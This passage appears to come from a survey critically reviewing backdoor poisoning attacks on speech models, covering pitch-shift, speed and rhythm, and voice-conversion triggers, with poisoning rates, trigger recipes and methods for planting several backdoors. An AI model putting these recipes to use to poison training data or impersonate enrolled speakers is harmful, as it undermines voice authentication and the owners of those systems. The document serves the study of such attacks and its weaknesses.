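The most detailed figures come from Xiong and colleagues, who in 2026 re-tested PBSM as a comparison for their phase attack. They used three-second clips from LibriSpeech and VoxCeleb1, three speaker identification models and a poisoning rate of 5%. PBSM's success rate was between 99.84% and 100% in all six combinations, higher than that of their own attack every time. The quality scores were far worse. Xiong and colleagues used three programs that predict the score listeners would give a recording on a scale from 1 to 5:

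| Predictor | Clean speech | PBSM | PBSM clips scoring above 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTMOS | 4.08 | 1.29 | 0% |
| NISQA | 4.07 | 1.85 | 1.1% |
| SSL-MOS | 4.31 | 3.14 | 44.9% |

PBSM's UTMOS score of 1.29 is close to the bottom of the scale. The damage was much milder by SSL-MOS, but PBSM ranked last among the seven attacks compared on all three predictors. Cai and colleagues say their spectrograms show no obvious anomaly, while Xiong and colleagues describe relatively visible changes.

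Part of the gap could come from what each group measured. A person who hears one high-pitched word from an unfamiliar speaker may well accept it as natural. The predictors rate audio quality, and processing flaws are more likely to show in three seconds of continuous speech. It is also unclear how well such predictors handle an inserted tone, and Xiong and colleagues did not ask people to rate these clips.

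The settings may matter more. Both groups raised the pitch by five semitones and give a length of 100 milliseconds. For Cai and colleagues, this is the length of the loud stretch that the attacker searches for, but Xiong and colleagues describe it as the length of the injected segment. If Xiong and colleagues inserted a 100-millisecond tone, it would be much easier to hear than the original, which was only a few milliseconds long. They also set an "extension parameter" to 150, which has no obvious counterpart in the published algorithm.

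Xiong and colleagues chose the settings for the re-test and had an interest in showing that their own attack sounds better. Cai and colleagues were also testing their own attack, with a yes-or-no question and five clips. The re-test is good evidence that PBSM can be very effective at a 5% poisoning rate and that at least one version of it badly damages speech. It can't show whether the pitch shift or the tone did the damage, because Xiong and colleagues scored only the two together.

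## Changes of speed and rhythm

Playing a recording at four-fifths of its normal speed makes it longer and the voice deeper. Software can also slow speech without lowering the pitch, so an attacker can use timing alone as a trigger. Yao and colleagues did this in random spectrogram rhythm transformation (RSRT), which stretches or squeezes the spoken part of a short clip. *Speed Master* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) changes the speed of longer recordings to fool speaker identification models. Other researchers have used speaking rate as a trigger in audio language models.

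### Resampling, time-stretching and rhythm change

Resampling spreads a waveform over more or fewer samples while the playback rate stays the same. Software can slow half a second of speech recorded at 16,000 samples per second by turning its 8,000 samples into 10,000, calculating values in between. Every cycle of the voice becomes 25% longer, so the pitch and the formants fall to 80% of their original frequencies. Time-stretching preserves the pitch by keeping each cycle at its original length, and fills the extra time by repeating some cycles. A rhythm change also preserves the pitch, but stretches some parts of the speech and squeezes others.

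The table shows how the three operations change a half-second clip of "yes" spoken at 200 Hz. Resampling and time-stretching use a rate of 0.8, which makes the clip 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as long. The rhythm change makes the vowel 1.5 times as long and shortens the sounds around it.

| | Original | Resampled | Time-stretched | Rhythm changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "y" | 100 ms | 125 ms | 125 ms | 80 ms |
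| "e" | 200 ms | 250 ms | 250 ms | 300 ms |
| "s" | 200 ms | 250 ms | 250 ms | 120 ms |
| Whole word | 500 ms | 625 ms | 625 ms | 500 ms |
| Pitch | 200 Hz | 160 Hz | 200 Hz | 200 Hz |
| Lowest formant of the vowel | 600 Hz | 480 Hz | 600 Hz | 600 Hz |
| Voice cycles in the vowel | 40 | 40 | 50 | 60 |

A trigger made by resampling is partly a pitch trigger. The drop from 200 to 160 Hz is about 3.9 semitones (12 × log₂(200/160)), a little less than PBSM's five-semitone shift, which worked as a trigger even without the added tone.

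When people slow down, they tend to lengthen vowels and pauses more than consonants, and their formants don't fall by a fixed factor. Natural slow speech is closer to the rhythm change in the table than to either of the uniform changes, though it doesn't quite match any of them.

### How RSRT alters a clip

RSRT works on a mel spectrogram with one frame every 16 milliseconds, so a one-second clip has about 62 frames. The attacker first locates the speech (voice activity detection) by averaging the mel values in each frame and keeping the continuous run of frames whose averages are at least 85% of the highest average. The mel values are presumably logarithms, because with plain energies this cut-off would be about one decibel below the loudest frame and would discard most of the word.

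The attacker then changes the number of frames. Suppose the speech fills 30 frames, or 480 milliseconds. To make it 1.5 times as long, the attacker picks 15 frames at random and repeats each one, which gives 45 frames, or 720 milliseconds. Repeating all 30 gives 60 frames. In general,

new length = T × (1 + γσ)

where T is the original number of frames, γ is the share of frames repeated and σ is the number of extra copies of each. The experiments used σ = 1. The printed algorithm writes each copy over the next frame instead of moving the later frames along, which would leave the end of the longer spectrogram empty, but the text and diagrams make the intention clear.

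Squeezing merges neighbouring frames at regular intervals. The merged frame takes 40% of its value from the earlier frame and 60% from the later one, so a band with a value of 10 in the first and 20 in the second gets a value of 16. Merging frames 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on reduces the 30 frames to 15. Merging only the first two of every three frames reduces them to 20.

A vocoder then turns the altered spectrogram back into sound. Yao and colleagues used HiFi-GAN, a pre-trained neural network that fills in the missing phase and fine harmonics based on the other speech it was trained on. They call RSRT "non-neural", but that is true only of the stretching and squeezing.

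Yao and colleagues also write that the vocoder and the victim's model need the same spectrogram settings, including the sampling rate and frame spacing. An attacker who can only alter training data might have to guess these settings.

Finally, the attacker adds pure silence before and after the speech to restore the clip's original length. In a one-second clip, the word shortened to 240 milliseconds needs 760 milliseconds of silence, and the word stretched to 960 milliseconds needs 40. A word longer than half a second would not fit at double length, and Yao and colleagues do not explain how they handled such clips.

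Despite its name, RSRT hardly changes the rhythm. At double length every frame appears twice, and at half length every pair of frames merges, so all the sounds in the word change by the same factor. At 1.5 times the length, the random choice of frames adds some unevenness. A 12-frame vowel would grow to 18 frames on average, and usually to between 16 and 20. RSRT is effectively time-stretching with silence added at the ends. *Pmeta-TLA* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) more accurately describes it as a change of speaking rate that keeps the timbre and pitch.

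### Results on keywords and emotions

Yao and colleagues tested RSRT on the ten-word task from both versions of Speech Commands, with four keyword-spotting networks. They doubled or halved the length of the speech. On the first version, success rates were between 99.91% and 99.97% with 150 to 200 poisoned clips (0.7% to 0.9% of the training data, based on their figure of 0.22% for 50 clips), and benign accuracy fell by 0.47 to 0.65 percentage points. On the larger second version, success rates were at least 99.05% with 250 to 300 clips, and benign accuracy fell by 1.04 to 1.52 points, more than under the voice-conversion attack they used for comparison.

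They also attacked three emotion recognition models, using acted English sentences from one dataset and recorded dialogues from another. Success rates ranged from 97.25% to 99.89% with 150 to 250 poisoned clips. Accuracy on ordinary recordings fell by no more than 1.61 points, even though speed is a cue to emotion (angry speech tends to be faster than sad speech).

Yao and colleagues conclude that RSRT needs fewer poisoned clips than other attacks. On the first version of Speech Commands, PBSM used 300 to 400 clips to reach success rates similar to RSRT's. But the tables give only the highest success rate for each attack and the number of clips that produced it. They don't show PBSM's success rate with 150 clips, so the size of RSRT's advantage is unclear.

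To check whether the processing damaged the speech, the researchers ran 500 altered clips through other speech systems. A speaker verification system matched 98.7% of the stretched clips and 97.6% of the squeezed ones to the original speaker, compared with 99.2% for untouched clips. A transcription system got 1.05% of the words wrong in stretched clips and 1.25% in squeezed ones. On PESQ, a measure of speech quality that runs from −0.5 to 4.5, the stretched clips scored 2.37, the squeezed clips 2.25 and clean speech 2.43. These scores are hard to interpret because PESQ normally compares a recording with its original, and a clean recording compared with itself should score close to the maximum.

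The checks cover the voice and the words but not the timing, the only thing the attacker deliberately changed. Yao and colleagues argue that rhythm is hard to check because no one can measure syllable lengths precisely. But noticing that a word lasts twice as long as usual takes little precision, although speakers differ in how fast they talk.

### Rhythm or traces of the vocoder?

Every triggered clip in these experiments went through the HiFi-GAN vocoder, while the clean clips did not. Vocoders can leave faint regularities in the sound, which detectors of synthetic speech use. The model could therefore have learned to detect the vocoder instead of the slow speech. The added silence is another possible cue. Ordinary Speech Commands clips contain room noise before and after the word, while RSRT replaces it with pure silence, which is easy to see in a log mel spectrogram.

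Yao and colleagues do not report a direct test, which would send clips through the vocoder with their timing unchanged, add the silence, and count how often the backdoored model gives the target label. The best evidence comes from their experiment that varied the length of the speech and the number of poisoned clips. The table shows the success rates.

| Length of the speech | 50 clips | 100 clips | 150 clips | 200 clips |
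|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 87.56% | 93.45% | 99.97% | 100% |
| 2/3 | 89.92% | 95.52% | 97.75% | 100% |
| 1.2 times | 10.67% | 65.67% | 78.91% | 86.75% |
| 1.5 times | 86.72% | 91.45% | 98.91% | 100% |
| 2 times | 77.99% | 87.85% | 99.10% | 100% |

The clips stretched by a fifth went through the same vocoder as the others and had the same kind of silence added. If the model had relied mainly on traces of the vocoder or on the added silence, the small stretch should have worked about as well as the large ones. With 50 poisoned clips it barely worked, so the amount of stretching clearly matters, at least when the attacker poisons few clips.

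This doesn't prove that the model learned the timing. It may instead have detected the repeated frames, since real speech almost never contains two identical frames in a row and a longer stretch has more of them. The vocoder may also make more mistakes on a heavily altered spectrogram than on one close to normal speech. Both kinds of trace would grow with the stretch, just as the change in timing does. With 200 clips, the success rate for the small stretch rose to 86.75%, perhaps because the model eventually learned the slight change of speed or because it began to use the vocoder's traces.

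Research on speaker identity at least makes it plausible that a model could learn from timing. Tomashenko, Vincent and Tommasi (2025), in *Exploiting Context-dependent Duration Features for Voice Anonymization Attack Systems*, built representations of speakers from the timing of their speech and write that rhythm and speaking rate contain important information about identity. Speed Master is more relevant evidence because it changes speed without a vocoder.

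### Speed Master: slower with and without the deeper voice

Speed Master has two modes, both with a default rate of 0.8. "Speed" mode resamples the recording, while "tempo" mode time-stretches it. At the default rate, speed mode lowers the pitch by almost four semitones, which is easy to hear if the listener knows the speaker, though Ye and colleagues say the mode may cause "slight pitch distortions".

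Tempo mode uses the WSOLA algorithm (waveform similarity overlap-add), which cuts the recording into short overlapping pieces and lays them down again at a different spacing. To slow speech to 0.8, it could take pieces that start 8 milliseconds apart and place them 10 milliseconds apart. At exactly that spacing, the peaks of one piece would often land on the troughs of the next, so WSOLA looks for the nearby position where the two waveforms match best and blends them there. The joins are usually hard to hear in a steady vowel, but they can smear a sharp sound such as "t".

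Ye and colleagues attacked two speaker identification models: RawNet3, which takes the raw waveform as input, and ECAPA-TDNN, which takes spectral features. Both were trained on LibriSpeech and VoxCeleb1. The attack poisoned 0.6% of the training data in speed mode and 2% in tempo mode, and changed the labels of the poisoned recordings.

| Model and data | Speed mode | Tempo mode |
|---|---|---|
| RawNet3, LibriSpeech | 98.87% | 98.72% |
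| RawNet3, VoxCeleb1 | 99.40% | 99.49% |
| ECAPA-TDNN, LibriSpeech | 99.63% | 99.39% |
| ECAPA-TDNN, VoxCeleb1 | 99.27% | 99.64% |

Benign accuracy fell by at most 0.7 percentage points. The choice of target speaker made little difference, as attacks on RawNet3 with five other targets had success rates between 98.40% and 99.67%.

The success rate above 99% at a poisoning rate of 0.6%, reported in the abstract, applies only to speed mode. With RawNet3, Ye and colleagues found that speed mode worked well at 0.4%, while tempo mode needed about 1.5%. When they sped the recordings up by a factor of 1.3 instead, the figures were 0.8% and 2%. Resampling shifts the pitch and formants of the whole recording, a change that speaker identifiers are designed to detect. Time-stretching leaves the average spectrum almost unchanged, so the model has to detect either that the sound changes more slowly over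 time or traces of the joins made by WSOLA.

The results in tempo mode show that an attack can work without lowering the voice's pitch and without a vocoder. They make it more likely that RSRT's victim models also learned something about timing, though the two attacks had different tasks and WSOLA leaves its own traces. Ye and colleagues believe they were the first to use a change of speed as a backdoor trigger. RSRT, which first appeared in 2024, makes a similar change to single words.

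Tempo mode also damages the sound less than speed mode. Ye and colleagues processed 1,000 LibriSpeech recordings and counted how many scored above 3 out of 5 on each of two automatic quality predictors. On UTMOS, 974 clean recordings passed, compared with 913 in tempo mode and 751 in speed mode. On NISQA, the counts were 925, 886 and 845, respectively. An attacker who chooses tempo mode for its better sound therefore has to poison more clips.

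They played 100 tempo-mode recordings through loudspeakers in a conference room and captured them with a portable recorder. The attack succeeded 90% of the time on both models, though with only 100 recordings, the true rate could plausibly be from about 83% to 94%. They had added simulated room echo and noise during training to strengthen the trigger, so poisoning with clean, studio-like clips might be less effective.

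The attack performs poorly with clean labels, which Ye and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. It did better in their tests against several common defenses. In the scenario that motivates the paper, an outsider whom the system would normally reject slows their voice and is accepted as an enrolled user. But the experiments use closed-set identification, where the model must always choose one of the enrolled speakers, so they don't show how a system that can reject strangers would respond.

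### Speeds that differ from the trained one

Ye and colleagues varied the rate used in training from 0.5 to 0.9 and from 1.1 to 1.5. The rate made little difference in speed mode, but in tempo mode the success rate fell below 90% at 1.1. They explain that a rate of 1.1 changes the recording less than 0.9 does, which is consistent with the recording becoming 9% shorter at 1.1 and 11% longer at 0.9. WSOLA cuts and joins the recording at every rate, so the weaker result at 1.1 suggests that the joins alone are not a sufficient trigger. As with RSRT, a small change in timing was harder to learn than a large one.

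These experiments show which speeds can serve as triggers, but the paper describes no test at a rate other than the trained one, so we can't tell from it how a model trained on speech slowed to 0.8 would react to speech at 0.7 or 0.9. Xiong and colleagues ran that kind of test on their own phase filter, but not on Speed Master.

The missing test matters to both the attacker and the model's owner. If the backdoor fires at any rate below about 0.9, the attacker doesn't need to match the training rate exactly, but people who happen to talk slowly might also set it off. If it fires only very close to 0.8, accidental activation is less likely, but the attacker has to process every recording exactly as in training and could not activate the backdoor just by talking slowly. Ye and colleagues argue that the trigger is stealthy because people naturally vary their speaking rate. The same variation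 could cause false activations, and they do not report how often these occur.

A useful experiment would test several speeds and include speech that people had slowed down themselves. If a model trained in tempo mode activated on speech slowed by software to 0.8 times its original speed, but not on a person talking at the same overall rate, it would have learned the uniform stretch or the traces of the software. The attack would then pose little risk of false activation.

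### Re-tests by other groups

Two groups that developed rival attacks have repeated Speed Master, both with a poisoning rate of 5%. Xiong and colleagues used speed mode at 0.8, in the same comparison that included PBSM. *Modulation-Based Backdoors* (2026), by Cai, Zhang and colleagues, who also created PBSM, does not give the speed setting. The table compares both groups' success rates with the original results for speed mode.

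| Model and data | Ye and colleagues, 0.6% poisoned | Xiong and colleagues, 5% poisoned | Cai and colleagues, 5% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECAPA-TDNN, LibriSpeech | 99.63% | 99.93% | 93.77% |
| ECAPA-TDNN, VoxCeleb1 | 99.27% | 99.72% | 98.32% |
| RawNet3, LibriSpeech | 98.87% | 92.59% | 94.32% |
| RawNet3, VoxCeleb1 | 99.40% | 95.95% | 95.61% |
| x-vector, LibriSpeech | not tested | 99.63% | 94.13% |
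| x-vector, VoxCeleb1 | not tested | 99.34% | 97.32% |

Cai and colleagues also tested an older model, d-vector, and got 97.56% on LibriSpeech and 96.78% on VoxCeleb1. Errors caused by the slowing alone are unlikely to explain these results, because with so many speakers, few of those errors would happen to pick the target.

The re-tests therefore confirm that a change of speed makes an effective trigger, but the most resistant model differs between them. Xiong and colleagues found RawNet3 the hardest to backdoor, and got a lower success rate on LibriSpeech than the original study despite poisoning eight times as much of the data. Cai and colleagues got their lowest success rate on ECAPA-TDNN, on which the attack almost always succeeded in the other two studies. The groups trained their models differently. On VoxCeleb1, for example, the clean ECAPA-TDNN identified 75.09% of recordings correctly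 in the study by Xiong and colleagues and 94.49% in the original. A difference of a few percentage points between models may therefore reflect training more than network design.

In the re-test by Xiong and colleagues, Speed Master succeeded 97.86% of the time on average across its six settings, slightly more often than their own attack at 97.00%. Its weakness was sound quality, with the slowed speech averaging 3.53 on the UTMOS predictor, compared with 4.08 for clean speech. The gap was smaller on the other two predictors, with 3.73 against 4.07 on NISQA and 4.13 against 4.31 on SSL-MOS.

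These scores are still higher than those Speed Master's creators reported. Xiong and colleagues found that 86.3% of the slowed recordings scored above 3 on UTMOS, compared with 75.1% for Ye and colleagues. Rivals had no reason to inflate the attack's scores, so the difference probably comes from the choice of recordings or the resampling software. Neither group asked listeners whether the slowed speech sounded odd, and an automatic score for overall quality may not reflect how unusually slow and deep the voice is.

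## Voice conversion: another person's timbre as the trigger

Voice conversion keeps the words of a recording but replaces the voice with that of a chosen person, so an attacker can use that person's timbre as the trigger. Slowing a recording by resampling also makes the voice sound deeper, but not like a particular person's. Two groups developed voice conversion attacks at about the same time. *VSVC* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) attacks keyword spotters and plants several voices in one model, each as the trigger for a different word. *Fake the Real* (Ye, Mao and colleagues, 2023) presents VCAttack, which works on speaker identification as well as keyword spotting.

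### How a converter changes the voice

A typical converter has three parts. A content encoder turns the recording into features that describe the speech sounds at each moment. A speaker encoder turns a recording of the target person into a single vector that describes their voice. A decoder generates new speech from the content features and the speaker vector.

The main difficulty is keeping the original voice out of the content features. During training, the converter takes the content features and the speaker vector from the same recording and learns to reconstruct that recording. If the content features held everything in it, the decoder could reconstruct it without using the speaker vector, and swapping in another person's vector would change nothing. Designers therefore make the content features too small to hold both the words and the voice, which forces the decoder to take the timbre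 from the speaker vector. After training, the attacker combines the content features from one person's recording of "right" with another person's speaker vector, and the decoder generates "right" in the second person's voice.

VCAttack uses FreeVC, a pre-trained converter of this type that needs only one recording of the target person. VSVC uses StarGANv2-VC, which has to be trained on recordings of the target voices. During training, one network converts speech and a second is trained to distinguish the result from real recordings of the target speaker. The first improves until the second can no longer do this reliably.

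In the notation used for other transformation triggers, the trigger is

F(x) = G(x, s)

where G is the converter and s is the target voice. The converted clip usually keeps the timing and much of the intonation of the original speaker, but takes on the target's resonances and typical pitch. Researchers call this a timbre trigger, although the pitch often changes too.

The result sounds like an ordinary voice because the converter adds no separate sound to the speech. Anyone who plays the clip hears a person saying "right", and without the original they have no reason to think someone else said it. Cai and colleagues base their design on the fact that people understand a sentence equally well whoever reads it, while a neural network may use the reader's timbre in its predictions.

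Small listening tests suggest that converted speech sounds normal. Ye and colleagues gave ten listeners ten VoxCeleb1 recordings each, along with the converted versions. The listeners agreed that each pair had the same content and found none of the recordings abnormal. In their preprint on VSVC and the pitch attack PBSM, Cai and colleagues report that ten listeners accepted all the VSVC clips as natural.

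These tests don't cover everything that someone checking a dataset might notice. If the attacker poisons 1% of the ten-word Speech Commands data using one voice, more than 200 clips labelled "left" will have that voice, or about 9% of all clips with the label. Each clip sounds ordinary, but it would be odd for one person to have so many clips under one label, and most of them would contain other words. In a speaker identification dataset, the poisoned clips are labelled with an enrolled person's name but don't sound like that person, which a listener could notice by comparing them with the person's other recordings.

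### VCAttack on keywords and speakers

Ye and colleagues imagine an attacker who works for a company that trains models for customers. The attacker can change the recordings and labels but not the training settings. The attack converts 1% of the training recordings to the target voice and gives them the target label. The table shows averages over five runs.

| Model | Task and data | Accuracy of clean model | Benign accuracy | Success rate |
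|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | Keywords, Speech Commands | 98.01% | 97.59% | 99.04% |
| WideResNet50 | Keywords, Speech Commands | 98.14% | 97.88% | 99.39% |
| SincNet | Speakers, TIMIT | 99.77% | 99.29% | 100% |
| RawNet3 | Speakers, VoxCeleb1 | 92.72% | 92.11% | 99.94% |

For comparison, Ye and colleagues added a fixed pattern to the lowest ten frequencies of the spectrogram, and this trigger had success rates between 99.84% and 100%. Voice conversion is therefore no more effective than a simple added pattern, but it sounds better. The added pattern clearly lowered the NISQA quality scores. The converted clips scored well, which they attribute to the converter improving speech quality.

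The attack was slightly more successful on speaker identification than on keywords. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the trigger changing the speaker's identity, which a speaker model is built to extract. Changing the target label or the recording from which FreeVC took the target voice made almost no difference, and the success rate stayed above 98% across these tests.

An attacker could also fool a speaker identifier without a backdoor, by converting their own voice into an enrolled person's. This ordinary impersonation requires a recording of the enrolled person and a good imitation. With VCAttack, the attacker can instead choose the voice of someone the system has never enrolled, and the poisoned model will identify it as the enrolled person's.

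### VSVC with a single voice

VSVC takes its target voices from VCTK, a collection of English speech from 109 people. The 2022 experiments used ten words from Speech Commands and four keyword-spotting networks. Cai and colleagues report an average success rate close to 97% with less than 1% of the training data poisoned. On the LSTM, poisoning 50 clips gave a 92% success rate, 72 percentage points higher than a 100-millisecond ultrasonic tone achieved. The tone did better on two of the convolutional networks, VGG16 and WideResNet, when the attacker poisoned few clips. Cai and colleagues give the same explanation for the difference as they did for PBSM, because voice conversion, like a pitch shift, changes the whole clip.

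The later experiments by Cai and colleagues used the same four networks as their tests of PBSM. With 1% of the data poisoned, success rates ranged from 92.3% to 99.6% with ten words and from 93.0% to 98.0% with thirty. Benign accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Five different voices, each used alone, gave similar results, so the attacker does not need to search for an unusually effective one. Cai and colleagues also suggest that attackers could use their own voices as the target.

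With clean labels, VSVC succeeded 73% of the time on average, eight percentage points below PBSM at the same poisoning rate. In the test where the model has to output the next word on a list, VSVC's success rate ranged from 81.3% for "go" to 95.1% for "left". Accuracy on ordinary recordings of "go" fell from 94.8% to 90.4%, a larger drop than with PBSM.

### Choosing voices for several backdoors

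An attacker can assign a different voice to each target word because there are many distinct voices. A clip converted to the first voice might make the model output "left", while the second voice produces "stop" and the third "go". If two voices were similar, the model would be trained on nearly identical poisoned clips with different labels, and one voice might then activate the backdoor meant for the other.

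VSVC therefore selects voices that differ as much as possible. It represents each voice by an x-vector, a list of numbers taken from inside a neural network that was trained to tell speakers apart. Recordings of the same person produce similar x-vectors. The attacker then calculates the distance between every pair of voices, which for two x-vectors a and b is

d(a, b) = √((a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + …)

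With 109 voices, there are 5,886 pairs. Real x-vectors typically contain hundreds of numbers, but the method is easier to follow with two. Suppose the attacker wants three voices and has four candidates, A = (0, 0), B = (1, 0), C = (6, 0) and D = (3, 4). Their distances are:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 5 | 4.5 |
| C | 6 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| D | 5 | 4.5 | 5 | 0 |

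The attacker starts with A and C, the pair farthest apart, and then adds the candidate farthest from both. B is only 1 away from A, while D is 5 away from both A and C, so the attacker adds D. Choosing three voices at random would give a 50% chance of including both A and B, which sound almost alike.

The later papers use this method but do not specify whether "farthest" means the distance from the nearest chosen voice or the total distance from all of them. The distance from the nearest voice is the safer measure, because a candidate can be far from most of the chosen voices and still be almost identical to one.

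The 2022 version goes through the speakers in order and accepts anyone whose distance from those already accepted is above a threshold. With a threshold of 4, it would also choose A, C and D. But with a threshold of 5.5, it would accept A and C and then reject D, leaving the attacker one voice short.

Cai and colleagues tested the selection with three voices on the ten-word task. The table compares the success rates with those for a single voice.

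| | LSTM | ResNet-18 | KWT | EAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One voice | 99.61% | 97.57% | 99.22% | 92.32% |
| Three voices, chosen at random | 89.10% | 91.24% | 92.34% | 87.65% |
| Three voices, chosen by distance | 92.77% | 97.78% | 97.03% | 93.78% |

Selecting voices rather than using random ones raised the success rate by 3.7 to 6.5 points. It also reduced the loss of benign accuracy relative to a clean model, from 0.5 to 2.8 points with random voices to between 0.1 and 1.6 points with selected ones. Three selected voices worked about as well as one on ResNet-18 and EAT, though the LSTM still lost almost seven points.

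Attacks using three randomly chosen voices succeeded around 90% of the time, so selecting the voices improves the attack but is not essential with only three. Selection should matter more with ten or twenty voices, because a random set of that size is much more likely to include two similar ones. The papers do not give the number of random trios tested, and a single unlucky trio could exaggerate the benefit of selection.

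Researchers have since continued to look for ways to plant more backdoors in one model. *EmoAttack* converts the emotion of the speech instead of the speaker's identity, and *SPBA* uses a speech language model to generate its triggers.

### Rearranged latents and partly converted words

Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) argue in *LRBA* that earlier triggers change speech in ways people can notice. Their attack uses VITS, a speech synthesiser that represents speech internally as numbers called latents. VITS contains a normalising flow, a reversible network that translates between two forms of these latents. LRBA uses the flow to rearrange the latents, generates speech from the result and gives that speech the target label. Li and colleagues report a high success rate at a very low poisoning rate, along with high ratings for sound quality. The ratings can't show whether the model learned the rearrangement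 or only learned to recognise speech generated by VITS.

Huang and colleagues are concerned about detection by software. In their 2026 paper on Pmeta-TLA, they argue that a defender could run a speaker verification system over the training data and catch clips in which the whole voice has changed. Their timbre leakage attack (TLA) therefore converts only part of each word:

1. A pre-trained speech model turns the clip into a sequence of vectors, each describing a short stretch of sound and the voice that produced it.
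2. A clustering algorithm sorts these vectors into groups of similar sounds, and the attacker picks one group.
3. For each vector in that group, the attacker finds the most similar vectors in recordings of the target speaker and substitutes their average. Similar vectors tend to represent the same speech sound, so the word stays intelligible.
4. A vocoder turns the altered sequence back into sound.

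In a clip of "yes", for example, the vowel might be in the target's voice while the other sounds keep the original one. The converted part can be large, because Huang and colleagues limit the number of groups to the length of the speech divided by 300 milliseconds. A one-second clip therefore has at most three groups, and the average group covers at least a third of the word.

They also developed a way to train several backdoors at once. Learning a backdoor can conflict with learning the ordinary task, because a change to the model that helps one may harm the other. Suppose the ordinary task calls for a change in the direction (1, 0) and a backdoor calls for (−1, 2). The −1 would undo progress on the ordinary task. A method called PCGrad removes the conflicting part and leaves (0, 2), which helps the backdoor without working directly against the ordinary task. In general, when the two gradients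 conflict, the backdoor's gradient g becomes

g − (g · m / ‖m‖²) m

where m is the gradient for the ordinary task. Pmeta-TLA combines this with meta-learning, which trains the model on several backdoors in such a way that it can pick up another one quickly.

The table shows the highest success rate in each setting and the number of poisoned clips per voice, for four networks trained on ten words from Speech Commands.

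| | ERes2Net | KWS-ViT | EAT-S | CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSVC, one voice | 99.13% (300) | 99.27% (350) | 98.53% (350) | 97.27% (400) |
| TLA, one voice | 98.93% (350) | 99.13% (400) | 98.60% (400) | 97.47% (450) |
| TLA, three voices | 98.80% (400) | 98.47% (450) | 98.20% (450) | 97.13% (450) |
| Pmeta-TLA, three voices | 99.67% (300) | 99.40% (320) | 99.13% (350) | 98.20% (450) |

Converting part of the word worked about as well as converting all of it, but required 50 more poisoned clips on every network. The position of the converted part (beginning, middle or end) made no significant difference. The special training raised the success rate by about one percentage point with three voices and reduced the number of clips needed on three of the four networks. In a separate test with five voices, meta-learning accounted for most of the reduction in clips and PCGrad for most of the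 increase in success rate. Attackers could later add a fourth voice to a Pmeta-TLA model with 250 to 280 clips, and attacks using that voice succeeded at least 97% of the time.

To use fewer poisoned clips in this way, the attacker must control the training procedure, whereas VSVC and TLA alone need only poisoned data. An attacker with that control has little reason to limit the number of poisoned clips, because the victim receives a finished model and may never see the training data.

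The main argument for TLA is that it escapes speaker verification, but Huang and colleagues report no speaker verification or listening tests of either TLA or VSVC. A word that changes voice partway through could even sound stranger than one spoken entirely in another person's voice. Their results show that a partial change of voice can serve as a trigger, but not whether it is harder to detect than a full change.

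### The voice or the converter?

A model might learn to recognise traces of the voice converter instead of the target speaker's timbre, as it might with the vocoder in the rhythm attack RSRT. Converters may also remove background noise, in which case the model could use unusually clean speech as a cue.

Three tests on a backdoored model would help separate these explanations. The first uses genuine recordings of the target person, which have the voice but no traces of conversion. The second uses the same converter with other target voices, so the traces remain but the voice is different. The third produces the target voice with a different converter. Ye and colleagues ran the first two.

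| What the model has learned | Genuine recordings of the target | Other voices, same converter | Target voice, different converter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target's timbre | Activate | Do not activate | Activates |
| The converter's traces | Do not activate | Activate | Does not activate |
| The two in combination | Do not activate | Do not activate | Does not activate |
| Result for VCAttack | 0% | 0% to 12.13% | Not tested |

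Ye and colleagues ran these tests on RawNet3, using three voices from LibriSpeech as triggers. They first checked that the backdoor did not depend on which sentence FreeVC took the voice from. With a different sentence from the same person, the success rates were 97.33%, 99.75% and 92.33%. When they converted the test recordings to other people's voices, ten of the twelve success rates were below 2%, and the other two were 7.74% and 12.13%. Genuine recordings of the three target speakers never activated the backdoor.

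So the model had learned the target's voice as FreeVC reproduces it. If it had only learned to detect FreeVC, other converted voices would have activated the backdoor almost every time. It also could not recognise the target's voice in a real recording.

This has at least two possible explanations. The backdoor may require both the target's timbre and the traces left by the converter. Alternatively, FreeVC may imitate the target imperfectly, since it works from only one recording of them, and the model may have learned the timbre of the imitation, which would still be a timbre trigger but not any real person's timbre. Researchers could test the first explanation by passing genuine recordings of the target through the converter's synthesis stage without changing the voice. If those recordings activated the backdoor, the traces would be a necessary part of the trigger. They could also use a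 speaker verification system to measure how closely the converted voice matches the real one.

Testing a second converter would also help show whether the backdoor responds only to FreeVC's output. If it does, the attacker has to keep using FreeVC, and a detector trained on that output might catch the attack. Ye and colleagues used only one converter. So did Cai and colleagues, who do not report a test with genuine recordings of their VCTK speakers either.

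The VSVC experiment with three voices still provides some evidence that the keyword spotters learned to tell the converted voices apart. StarGANv2-VC produced all three voices, and each had a different target word. A model that could detect only that a clip had been converted would have to guess the word and would be right about a third of the time. The actual success rates with selected voices were between 92.77% and 97.78%, which is too high for such a model. The keyword spotters may also have relied on traces that StarGANv2-VC leaves in all the converted voices.

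The same reasoning is weaker for Pmeta-TLA. In the attack with several voices, as Huang and colleagues describe it, each voice is paired with one original word and one target word. A model could therefore produce the target word by detecting that a clip had been through the vocoder and recognising the original word, without distinguishing the voices. Running clips through the speech model and vocoder without replacing any vectors would be a simple control, but the paper does not report one.

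The result for genuine recordings may not apply to every model. RawNet3 takes the raw waveform, which preserves fine details of the converter's output. The keyword spotters in the VSVC experiments took log mel spectrograms, which discard some of those details, so they might depend more on timbre and respond to the target speaker's real voice. If so, attackers who used their own voices as the target, as has been suggested, could trigger the backdoor just by talking, but so might anyone who sounded like them. With a model like the RawNet3 one, the attackers would have to convert even their own speech first.

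## Emotional tone, accent and speaking rate in audio language models

An attacker who uses emotion as a trigger might be able to activate a backdoor just by talking, since people can sound angry or sad without any software. Two groups have used emotional tone to attack speaker identifiers and keyword spotters. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested emotional tone as a trigger in audio language models in *Hidden in the Noise*, along with accent, speaking rate and volume.

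### How emotion changes speech

Schoof and colleagues describe emotional prosody as how feelings change a person's tone of voice through pitch, loudness, speaking rate and pauses. Voice quality usually changes too, because the vocal folds close abruptly in a tense, angry voice and more gently in a breathy one. An angry "stop" tends to be louder, faster and higher than a neutral one, while a sad "stop" tends to be quieter, slower and lower.

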